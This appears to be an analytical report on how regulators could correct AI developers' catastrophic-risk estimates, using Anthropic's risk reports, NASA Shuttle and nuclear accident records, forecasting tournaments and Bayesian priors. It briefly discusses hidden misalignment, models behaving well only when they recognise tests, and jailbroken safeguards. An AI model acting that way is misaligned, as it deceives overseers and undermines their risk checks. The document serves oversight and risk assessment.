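Suppose a developer has released ten models and found no hidden misalignment in any of them. Even if its checks were perfect and the models were independent, the developer could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of hidden misalignment above about 26%. If the checks catch half of all cases, the figure rises to about 52%. The actual evidence is weaker still, because each model inherits much of its training from the last. A model that has been in use for a year without trouble is better evidence than one that has only passed its tests, but it's also likely to be less capable than the model under review.

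Besides this argument, Anthropic cites experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the new models, and its alignment assessment. Each of the four arguments supports "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and Anthropic concludes "very unlikely" from all four together. This is reasonable if the arguments fail independently. For example, two independent checks that each miss 10% of cases will both miss only 1%. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests on earlier models and on the new one could fail for the same reason, and the combined miss rate would stay close to 10%.

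Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". A sudden change would make the whole reference class a poor guide, much as the costs of tram lines would be a poor guide to the cost of the first high-speed railway. The incidents of 2026 show that experience with earlier models can include events the developer hasn't discovered yet, but they don't show that a sudden change has happened.

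### One developer and one reviewer

This record addresses catastrophic risk more directly than any other. The claims come from a company deciding how to use and release its own models, so the incentives also match, and each claim is dated. If anyone knew how the claims had turned out, a regulator could give them a relevance weight close to 1.

The reports' overall conclusions can't be checked against outcomes, but some of the smaller claims behind them can. Anthropic told METR that training pressure on its model's reasoning was negligible, then found that it may not have been. It counted a missing survey answer as a "no", found three incidents when there were four, and in February left contractors off its list of users exempt from the classifiers. All four errors made the risk look lower than it was. This suggests a tendency to understate risk, but people look mainly for errors in this direction,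 as they do with capability scores. The errors also differ greatly in importance, and it is hard to say how much any of them should change the overall risk estimate.

The greatest weakness is the small number of cases. The five METR reviews all concern one developer, and two of them cover successive versions of the same argument about automated research. METR also wrote all five, often drawing on what it had learned from the previous one, so they provide less information than five separate cases would.

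They may also be a poor guide to other companies. Anthropic invited these reviews, published the criticism and disclosed several of its own mistakes, which a company with more to hide might not have done. A regulator who applied Anthropic's error rate to a developer that has never allowed such a review could easily underestimate that developer's error rate.

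## Do errors on frequent claims predict errors on rare disasters?

A regulator who uses failed safeguards, low test scores or missed deadlines to correct an estimate of catastrophic risk assumes that people who are wrong about these fairly common things are wrong in a similar way about disasters. Nobody can test this for AI yet. But NASA and the nuclear industry both estimated the chance of rare disasters and then had a few, and we can compare those estimates with their estimates of more common events.

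### NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100, according to the space news site collectSPACE. Over the next 30 years, NASA lost two crews in 135 flights, or one per 68 flights, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been.

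The early flights were much more dangerous than this average. NASA's safety office later recalculated the risk in hindsight and got 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the Challenger disaster. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) explains that the risk barely fell over those 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The recalculated figures are also estimates, and if they are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. Either it was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high.

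*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) lists two other estimates from the period. The table compares all four estimates with the actual losses and the recalculated risk.

| Source of estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Compared with 2 losses in 135 flights | Compared with about 1 in 10 for early flights |
|---|---|---|---|
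| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 times too low | 10,000 times too low |
| Consultants' engineering judgement, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 15 to 150 times too low | 100 to 1,000 times too low |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.5 times too low | 10 times too low |
| Analysis making more use of failure data, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 2 times too high | 3.5 times too low |

These people were all estimating the same risk for the same vehicle, but an uplift based on the engineers' record would have barely changed the managers' figure. According to Big Think, the physicist Richard Feynman, who examined NASA's calculations after the Challenger accident, noted that the managers believed "or claimed to believe" their number. An AI regulator would likewise need to know whether a risk claim came from a developer's technical staff or from executives preparing a launch.

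We can also use NASA to test directly whether ordinary errors carry over to disasters, because its cost estimates were wrong too. Benjamin and colleagues roughly estimate that the Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate, after adjusting for inflation. If a regulator had multiplied the risk estimates by 4.6, the managers' 1 in 100,000 would have become about 1 in 22,000, which is still 300 times too low. The engineers' 1 in 100 would have become 1 in 22, which is too high for the programme as a whole but too low for its early flights. The cost record would therefore have been a fair guide to the engineers' error but useless for correcting the managers' estimate.

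Benjamin and colleagues also estimate how far off a careful analysis would have been, by removing from NASA's hindsight model what its builders had learned from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times this reduced model's estimate just before the Challenger flight, and about three times its estimate before the 87th flight. NASA's engineers already knew of the two dangers involved, rubber seals failing in the cold and foam from the fuel tank damaging the Shuttle, but earlier successes had made people overconfident.

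### Nuclear estimates, from failed parts to meltdowns

The nuclear industry estimates accident risk through probabilistic risk assessment, which involves tracing the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and adding up their probabilities. The usual measure is core damage, meaning the fuel has overheated enough to threaten public health if radioactive material escapes. The first full study of this kind, published in the United States in 1975, put the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

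By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

The industry has also estimated how often events much more common and much rarer than meltdowns occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the more common events. For the rarer ones, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compare calculations with experience in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*.

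| What analysts estimated | How the estimates turned out |
|---|---|
| Failures of individual components | Roughly right |
| Events that can start an accident, from early expert judgement | Too high |
| Core damage | 3 to 10 times too low |
| Large releases of radioactive material | 20 to 40 times too low |
| Losses above $1 billion | About 100 times too low |

Anyone who had checked only the frequent estimates would have found nothing to correct, or would have lowered the risk estimate. The component estimates aren't an entirely independent check, because analysts derive them from operating experience. The bottom rows also rest on weak evidence. Sornette and colleagues count two to four large releases where the calculations predict 0.1, and they warn that numbers this small don't support broad conclusions. For billion-dollar losses, they compare a risk curve from the 1970s with a list of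 99 accidents at many kinds of nuclear facility.

Still, there is good reason to expect larger errors for rarer events. A severe accident usually requires several safeguards to fail one after another, so small errors about each one multiply. Suppose four safeguards must all fail for a disaster to happen, and analysts think each has a 10% chance of failing when the real figure is 20%. They would calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, but the true chance would be 16 in 10,000. Similarly, if an AI developer understates each of the three factors in its risk estimate by half, the overall estimate will be an eighth of what it should be.

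The frequent accidents also account for little of the harm. In the data that Sornette and colleagues use, a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare, so the few largest accidents make up most of the total. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in its database.

After Chernobyl, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, and Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the share that became severe. If that is right, disasters fell in proportion to small incidents, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from the small ones. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, which uses a larger set of accidents, finds that the distribution of damage changed shortly after Three Mile Island in 1979, so the proportion may not be stable.

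### Which accidents and reactors to count

There is no authoritative public list of nuclear accidents (*Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, 2014), and researchers who count them get very different rates. The NRC collected several estimates made after Fukushima. The last column compares each with 5 in 100,000, the typical core damage frequency that American plants calculate for themselves.

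| What the researchers counted | Core damage per reactor-year | Compared with plants' calculations |
|---|---|---|
| US power reactors at inland sites | 1 in 10,000 | 2 times as high |
| All power reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 2 in 10,000 | 4 times |
| All power reactors, with Fukushima as three accidents | 4 in 10,000 | 8 times |
| The same, plus several older accidents, some at early or experimental reactors | 8 in 10,000 | 16 times |
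| Only reactors with the same types of containment as Fukushima's | 20 in 10,000 | 40 times |

Fukushima can reasonably be counted as one accident or three, because one tsunami caused three reactors to melt down. Someone counting AI failures faces the same choice when one jailbreak defeats ten models that share a safeguard.

The NRC considers such figures too coarse for formal decisions because they treat all reactors as interchangeable and ignore decades of improvements. Among American plants alone, calculated risks differ by a factor of more than ten. But the NRC thinks a large gap between calculated and observed rates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. Raju (2014) goes further in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, finding that the accident record is enough to rule out the industry's calculated frequencies, even allowing for changes in safety over time.

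The American record alone can't settle the argument. It contains one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. The NRC calculates that this is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 80 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, a range that includes the plants' own estimate.

### Could a regulator borrow these factors for AI?

Benjamin and colleagues use their results to propose something close to an uplift for disasters. They suggest roughly doubling the calculated risk of a new system if its builders use familiar technology, are under little time pressure and put safety above cost. They suggest multiplying the risk by about five if the technology is new, time pressure is significant and managers care at least as much about cost or schedule as about safety. Under extreme time pressure, the factor rises to as much as ten.

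The factors suggested in this scale apply only to estimates from a full risk analysis whose results fit experience with similar systems, and no AI developer has published such an analysis. If one did, it would seem to belong near the top of the scale, where an estimated annual chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 would be raised to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000. Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research, which relied mainly on a staff survey, is closer to the 1982 engineering judgement about the Shuttle, which was 100 to 1,000 times too low for early flights.

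The scale also rests on very little evidence. Most of its levels are each based on a single launch system, such as the Delta rocket for doubling and the Soviet Soyuz family for the factor of ten. Benjamin and colleagues matched the working conditions to the error factors afterwards. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether time pressure, new technology or something else caused the larger errors. Researchers also tend to study industries that had famous accidents rather than ones that estimated their risks correctly and had no disasters, so published error factors are probably higher than typical ones.

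Another difference is that much of the catastrophic risk from AI involves people who deliberately attack safeguards and change their methods when one doesn't work, or models that might do so themselves. Rubber seals and cooling pumps don't fail on purpose, and Sornette and colleagues note that nuclear risk assessments cover only unintentional human errors. The error factor for a safeguard under attack could be much larger than for a machine, and we can't estimate how much larger from the Shuttle and nuclear records.

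### A forecasting tournament that tested the link

Another way to test the assumption is to ask the same people about both frequent and rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The institute reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts in relevant fields and 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Participants answered 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores to human extinction, and tried to persuade each other.

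They mostly failed. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each participant's accuracy on these questions with their views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy is limited evidence of whose long-run estimates to trust.

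A regulator can't use the scores to decide which camp to believe. Skill on short-run questions could still be useful for long-run ones, but nobody knows the right answers to the long-run questions, so this can't be checked. Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to separate skill from luck. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

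The errors on particular subjects are more informative than the overall scores. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. The experts' better forecasts on these four questions don't show that their higher estimate of extinction risk is also more accurate, because someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

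*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Two people can therefore have nearly the same record on near-term questions and still disagree enormously about catastrophe. In a follow-up project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants then worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. A regulator could sensibly do the same, because a question on which both sides expect the same answer can't help to decide between them.

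People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. A commenter on the institute's announcement noticed that when researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. A fivefold uplift means little if the format of the question can change the estimate that much. An employee of the institute replied to the commenter that the size of the effect had surprised its researchers, but that they thought it was probably weaker for the tournament's participants.

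### Too many reference classes, or none

The nuclear figures illustrate the reference class problem. A single reactor belongs to many groups, such as all power reactors, American reactors and reactors at inland sites. Each group has its own accident rate, and the data don't show which group is the right one for that reactor. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that people who define probability as a frequency face this problem, and that versions of it arise in the other main accounts of probability, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. So a developer that rejects every reference class and relies on its own judgement still faces the problem, but its comparisons are harder to see.

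Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that no reference class is perfect but argue that some fit much worse than others. Car insurers can choose between several sets of past drivers and get answers that differ by perhaps 20%. The comparisons for a country leaving the eurozone are much looser. They argue that human extinction from AI is so unlike any past event that comparisons don't justify a probability estimate. They make an exception for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones. A long list of minor AI incidents doesn't allow this, since nobody has a comparable theory connecting small AI failures to large ones.

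Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects reference classes of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and examines how often those events ended in extinction or a rough equivalent. The results vary widely between classes. The table gives them for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
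| Species wiped out by a newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The chance of extinction by 2070 comes out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one averages the classes.

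Some of the figures come mostly from the formula, not from history. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption that the next invention after *n* harmless ones has a risk of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven harmless inventions give 6% and 81 give 0.6%, close to the two ends of the range in the table. A researcher who groups all weapons together will therefore get a higher risk from the same history than one who lists them separately.

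Freitas-Groff responds to the objection that each side can pick the reference class it likes. The reply is that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to get a high or low number. This is a reasonable defence of using reference classes to start an argument, but it is not much help to a regulator who has to defend one figure to a company.

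But a regulator who corrects a developer's claim is asking how wrong developers tend to be. There are past cases of developers being wrong, even though there are none of AI causing extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can show who is good at estimating very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overestimates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher. These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If both predicted the same events, something like 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule, but developers won't make that many resolved claims either.

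The difficulty is much smaller when a forecaster underestimates a risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because scoring rules can penalize this heavily once the event happens. Suppose developers make 300 claims that something has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the real chance is 1 in 100. The chance of seeing at least two failures is then 80%, compared with 4% if the claims were right. A few hundred cases can therefore reveal a tenfold understatement of a risk of this size, but not of a one-in-a-million risk.

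### Correcting one factor at a time

Supporters of proxy records can answer part of the reference class objection by splitting the estimate of catastrophic risk into factors. A record of broken safeguards can correct the estimated chance that a particular safeguard fails if the safeguards in the record resemble it, even if the recorded failures don't resemble a catastrophe. The NRC makes a similar distinction when it rejects the idea that all reactors are interchangeable but accepts that their components roughly are.

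The nuclear record also shows a limit to this answer. The estimates for components were about right, but the estimates for whole reactors were still too low because some accidents followed paths that the analysts had left out. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked adequate instruments, which the 1975 study hadn't considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions beyond the scope of any risk analysis then in use. Correcting the failure rates of components such as pumps would not have accounted for either accident.

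Something like this has already happened with AI safeguards, when Anthropic's classifiers weren't running on its contractors' traffic. Correcting each factor separately also misses failures with a common cause. Sornette and colleagues criticise nuclear assessments for treating each reactor in isolation, and at Fukushima one tsunami disabled several reactors. A single cause can also affect several factors in an AI risk estimate.

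### Leaving the estimate alone is also a choice

A regulator that accepts a developer's estimate unchanged assumes that the estimate has no error, even if the developer cites uncertainty as the reason to accept it. Benjamin and colleagues make this point about NASA, which requires margins for cost, schedule and weight but had not required one for the chance of losing a crew. They write that omitting this margin amounts to assuming that the overlooked risks are small compared with the known ones. In 2014 NASA's safety advisory panel asked for "a healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable one.

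This is a good argument against treating zero as the neutral choice, but a regulator can't use it to choose another number, or even to decide whether to raise the estimate. Early nuclear experts overestimated how often accidents would be set off, and many AI experts overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. Where the only evidence is a weak proxy, a large correction might make the estimate worse.

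A regulator could also correct an estimate that is already cautious. The NRC wants analysts to make their estimates as realistic as they can and regulators to add caution afterwards, when they make the decision. An AI developer that has assumed the worst about its model's abilities, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, has already put some caution into its estimate. If a regulator adds an uplift based on developers who hadn't done so, the result will be too high. The developer would then have a reason to remove its own caution, so a regulator needs to ask for the realistic estimate and the safety margin separately.

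### When models change faster than the record grows

A rocket's track record can go out of date quickly even when the basic technology stays the same. For 19 launch systems that began flying between 1957 and 1998, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, say that risk models tend to describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already fixed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. An uplift calculated from a rocket's first flights would therefore be too high for its hundredth flight.

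Risk can also go up. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More foam broke off and hit the Shuttle, and NASA later recalculated the chance of losing a crew and found that it had risen by about 80%. An unpublished analysis from 1998 had put that chance at 1 in 234.

AI developers replace their models much faster than NASA changed the Shuttle. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in about 18 months. Suppose a regulator wants 30 resolved claims about a developer's safeguards and gets ten a year. Collecting them will take three years, and by then most will concern models that the developer has already replaced. If the regulator uses only claims from the last six months, it will have about five.

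How much this matters depends on why the developer was wrong. Errors caused by optimism or commercial pressure can last for decades. Flyvbjerg found no improvement in transport cost forecasts over 70 years, and a study of 34 missions by researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found that the agency had not become better at setting cost reserves in 20 years. If an AI company habitually interprets ambiguous evidence in its own favour, its claims about old models are still useful evidence of how it will describe the next one.

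Technical errors go out of date much sooner than errors of judgement. A jailbreak that exploited a weakness in one classifier is little evidence about a classifier built differently. A regulator could therefore record the cause of each error and give old technical errors less weight than old errors of judgement, although the cause will often be disputed.

Even if a developer's past errors were consistent, they become a poor guide to its future errors if new models make its evidence less reliable. Suppose a company has always understated risk by half, using tests that its models did not recognise as tests. If its next model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them, the company can interpret the results as it always has and understate risk by far more than before.

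## From a count of past errors to a correction

Suppose a developer claims that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. This invented claim is the product of three factors:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The developer puts the chance that the model is capable enough at 0.05, the chance that the safeguards then fail at 0.02, and the chance that catastrophe follows at 0.1. A regulator wants to correct the claim using a record of past errors.

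### Why nobody can check the final number

The direct way to check the claim is to count catastrophes, and so far there have been none. After *n* model-years (years of use added up over all models) without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per model is below about 3/*n*, by the same arithmetic as for hours spent looking for jailbreaks. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged doctors to remember it when they read that a complication has never happened.

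By this rule, supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With 50 models in use at a time, that would take 600 years.

A regulator might accept a best guess instead of an upper limit. For an event that has never occurred, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*). By that formula, the developer would need 4,000 model-years without an event, or 80 years with 50 models.

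These figures also assume that the model-years are independent, which they aren't if the models share training methods and safeguards. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined this assumption for a nuclear plant's safety system. They found that it can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

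Earlier knowledge can make up for a short record. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. But radiologists knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. When Winkler and colleagues started from that figure and assumed the new agent was probably no more than five times as dangerous, the upper limit fell to 0.11%. AI has no counterpart to the old agent, so whoever supplies the starting figure for catastrophic risk largely determines the resulting estimate.

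Testers can also establish a low upper limit on a model's success rate with fewer attempts by splitting a task into steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test in which AI models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. Forty failed attempts at a whole task would put the upper limit on its success rate at about 9%, at the 97.5% confidence level they use. When the forty failures are spread over four steps, all of which the model must pass, the limit for one complete run is about 1 in 17,000.

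That improvement assumes that the steps don't share a hidden cause. If one thing decides all four steps, such as whether the model is really trying, the limit goes back to 9%. The limit also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate from the same record that the risk of success stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress. They also assume, without testing it, that a model does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points.

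### Factors and odds instead of percentages

Flyvbjerg's uplifts are percentages, which suit costs because a railway seldom costs many times its estimate. Estimates of small probabilities can be wrong by much more, as the Shuttle managers' figure was. Raising a 1 in 10,000 risk by 57% gives about 1 in 6,400, which would change few decisions. An uplift for small probabilities therefore has to multiply the estimate by a factor such as 10.

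Multiplying a large probability by a correction factor can give a result above 1, so a regulator can multiply the odds instead. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 10 gives odds of 10, which is a probability of 0.91. The same correction raises a probability of 0.02 to 0.17 and a probability of 0.0001 to almost exactly 0.001.

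Multiplying the odds by 10 adds the logarithm of 10 to the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Working with logarithms also gives sensible averages. Suppose one estimate was ten times too low and another ten times too high, so the correction factors are 10 and 0.1. Their plain average is about 5, which would suggest that estimates are typically five times too low. Their logarithms cancel out, so the average of the logarithms correctly implies no correction.

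### How many cases a record is worth

Cases from the same company tend to resemble each other. The usual formula for the effective sample size allows for this:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of cases and *m* is the number in each group. The correlation ρ is 0 if cases in the same group are unrelated and 1 if they always turn out alike.

The 480 scores on the White House commitments cover 16 companies, with 30 scores each. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 480 scores count as about 49 independent ones. METR's five reviews of Anthropic form a single group. If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the five reviews count as about 1.7 independent ones.

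Both correlations are guesses. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.2, though with a very wide range. At 0.1, the 480 scores would be worth 123 independent ones. A higher correlation seems reasonable for AI companies, because a company's disclosure habits affect all 30 of its scores. Some evidence from AI testing supports this. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, the margin of error can more than triple once analysts allow for repeated answers to the same question. If it triples, the raw count must be divided by nine to get the effective sample size, which is close to the 9.7 above.

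Collecting more scores on the same companies soon adds little. However many scores a company has, it counts as at most 1/ρ independent cases, or 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. Increasing the scores per company from 30 to 300 would raise the effective sample size only from 49 to 53. Doubling the number of companies to 32 would double the effective sample size, but there aren't that many frontier developers.

The number of cases matters even more when a regulator wants a cautious correction. Flyvbjerg's 80% uplift is the overrun that four-fifths of past projects stayed within. With only five past errors, the most cautious correction available is the largest of them. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* (Pál and Makai, 2002) gives the chance that the largest of *n* independent values exceeds the true level as 1 − *q*ⁿ, where *q* is 0.8 for the 80% level. For five errors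 this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so about one time in three even the largest error on record would fall short of the 80% level. It takes 14 cases to raise that chance from 67% to 95%.

With 14 cases, though, the largest error will usually be well above the 80% level, and half the time it will be above the 95% level. Nuclear engineers use the same method with 59 computer runs to be 95% sure of covering the 95% level. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* that the method tends to overshoot substantially.

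### Adding twelve failures to the developer's estimate

To correct the safeguard factor in the example, the regulator first has to decide how firmly to believe the developer's 0.02. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to express this. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and Winkler and colleagues explain that it carries as much information as having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. Beta(0.2, 9.8) has an average of 0.02 and carries as much information as ten cases. It puts about three-quarters of the probability on failure rates below 2%.

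The regulator then adds a record of *f* failures in *n* cases, and multiplies both numbers by a relevance weight *w* between 0 and 1:

corrected factor = (*a* + *wf*) / (*a* + *b* + *wn*)

Suppose the record contains 12 failures in 12 cases, like the 12 published defences that researchers overcame in 2025. At *w* = 0.25, the corrected factor is (0.2 + 3)/(10 + 3), or about 0.25. The table shows how the whole claim changes with the weight.

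| Relevance weight | Cases added | Safeguard factor | Claim rises by a factor of | Corrected yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 4 | 1 in 2,650 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 6 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 12 | 1 in 810 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.39 | 19 | 1 in 520 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.55 | 28 | 1 in 360 |

The estimated risk varies 28-fold across the rows because of *w* alone, which is a judgement about how much academic defences resemble the developer's safeguards. Much of the increase comes at low weights. Even if a regulator thinks the resemblance is very slight and sets *w* to 0.05, the estimated risk nearly quadruples.

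The low weights have such a large effect because the developer's 0.02 counts as only ten cases. In the next table, the average stays at 0.02 while the number of cases it counts as varies. Statisticians call this number the strength of the prior.

| Prior | Strength in cases | Increase at *w* = 0.25 | Increase at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.04, 1.96) | 2 | 30 | 43 |
| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 10 | 12 | 28 |
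| Beta(2, 98) | 100 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Beta(20, 980) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

When every case in the record is a failure, the correction depends only on the ratio of *wn* to the strength of the prior. A developer therefore gains as much by persuading the regulator to make the prior four times as strong as by getting the relevance weight cut to a quarter.

A strong prior needs supporting evidence. Training slides from the NRC use Beta(0.957, 190) for the chance that a component fails to start, which is like having seen about one failure in 191 cases. That prior comes from a study of past failure rates at American nuclear plants. An AI developer who wanted a prior this strong would have to show a similar number of comparable cases, and a few internal tests wouldn't be enough.

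The result is uncertain even after the regulator has settled on a weight and a prior. At *w* = 0.25 with the original prior, the table gives 0.25 as the average for the safeguards' failure rate, but there is a 90% chance that the rate lies anywhere between roughly 0.08 and 0.45.

### Choosing the relevance weight

Statisticians have a name for this way of discounting older data, the power prior, and have long disagreed about how to choose the weight. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula. For cases that either fail or hold, the weight that gives the best predictions is

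*w* = 1 / (2*nD* + 1)

where *n* is the number of cases in the record. *D* measures how far their failure rate differs from the rate in the new case, and is 0 if the two are the same. Unless *D* is 0, the whole record can never be worth more than 1/(2*D*) cases, however long it gets.

Suppose the academic defences in the record have a true failure rate of 90%. The best weight for the twelve cases then depends on the true failure rate of the developer's safeguards. The formula assumes larger samples than this, so the figures are only a rough guide.

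| True failure rate of the developer's safeguards | Best weight | What the twelve cases are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 12 cases |
| 70% | 0.26 | 3.2 cases |
| 50% | 0.10 | 1.2 cases |
| 2% | 0.013 | 0.15 cases |

The regulator still has to use judgement, because choosing a weight from the table requires the failure rate that is in dispute. If the developer is right about the 2%, the best weight is about 0.013 and the claim should rise by a factor of only 1.7. If the safeguards fail 70% of the time, the best weight is about 0.26, and the corrected factor is still far too low.

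The regulator can't easily get the weight from data either. Estimating it requires outcomes for safeguards like the developer's as well as for the academic ones, and even then the estimate tends to give the academic outcomes too little weight. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that as data accumulate, the estimated weight goes to 0 if the old and new data conflict, but doesn't go to 1 even if they agree perfectly.

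Reznik finds that using double the best weight reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, so the regulator needs only a rough idea of how different the cases are. Reznik also finds that discounting a whole record works better than taking a smaller sample from it at full weight. If the twelve defences are equally relevant, the regulator should therefore count each as a quarter of a case instead of using only three at full weight.

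The weight also has to allow for cases that aren't independent. If the correlation between cases, ρ, is 0.3, twelve defences broken by overlapping teams count as only about 2.8 independent cases, which implies a weight of 0.23. A regulator who also thinks academic defences are only half as relevant as deployed ones should use a weight of about 0.12, which multiplies the developer's risk estimate by about seven.

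Changing the weight cannot fix a record that measures the wrong thing. Experts broke all twelve defences, and many real attackers are less skilled, but twelve failures out of twelve move the estimate towards 100% at any weight above 0. If only half of the defences would have failed against the attackers the developer's estimate covers, the regulator should enter 6 failures instead of 12. At *w* = 0.25, the claim then rises by a factor of 6.5 instead of 12.

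One way to handle the disagreement is to report a range. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst result across a set of assumptions instead of choosing one. If the regulator accepts any weight from 0.05 to 0.5 and any prior strength from 10 to 100 cases, the corrected risk in the example lies between 1 in 7,700 and 1 in 520. The range makes the disagreement visible, but the worst case depends on which extreme assumptions the regulator accepts.

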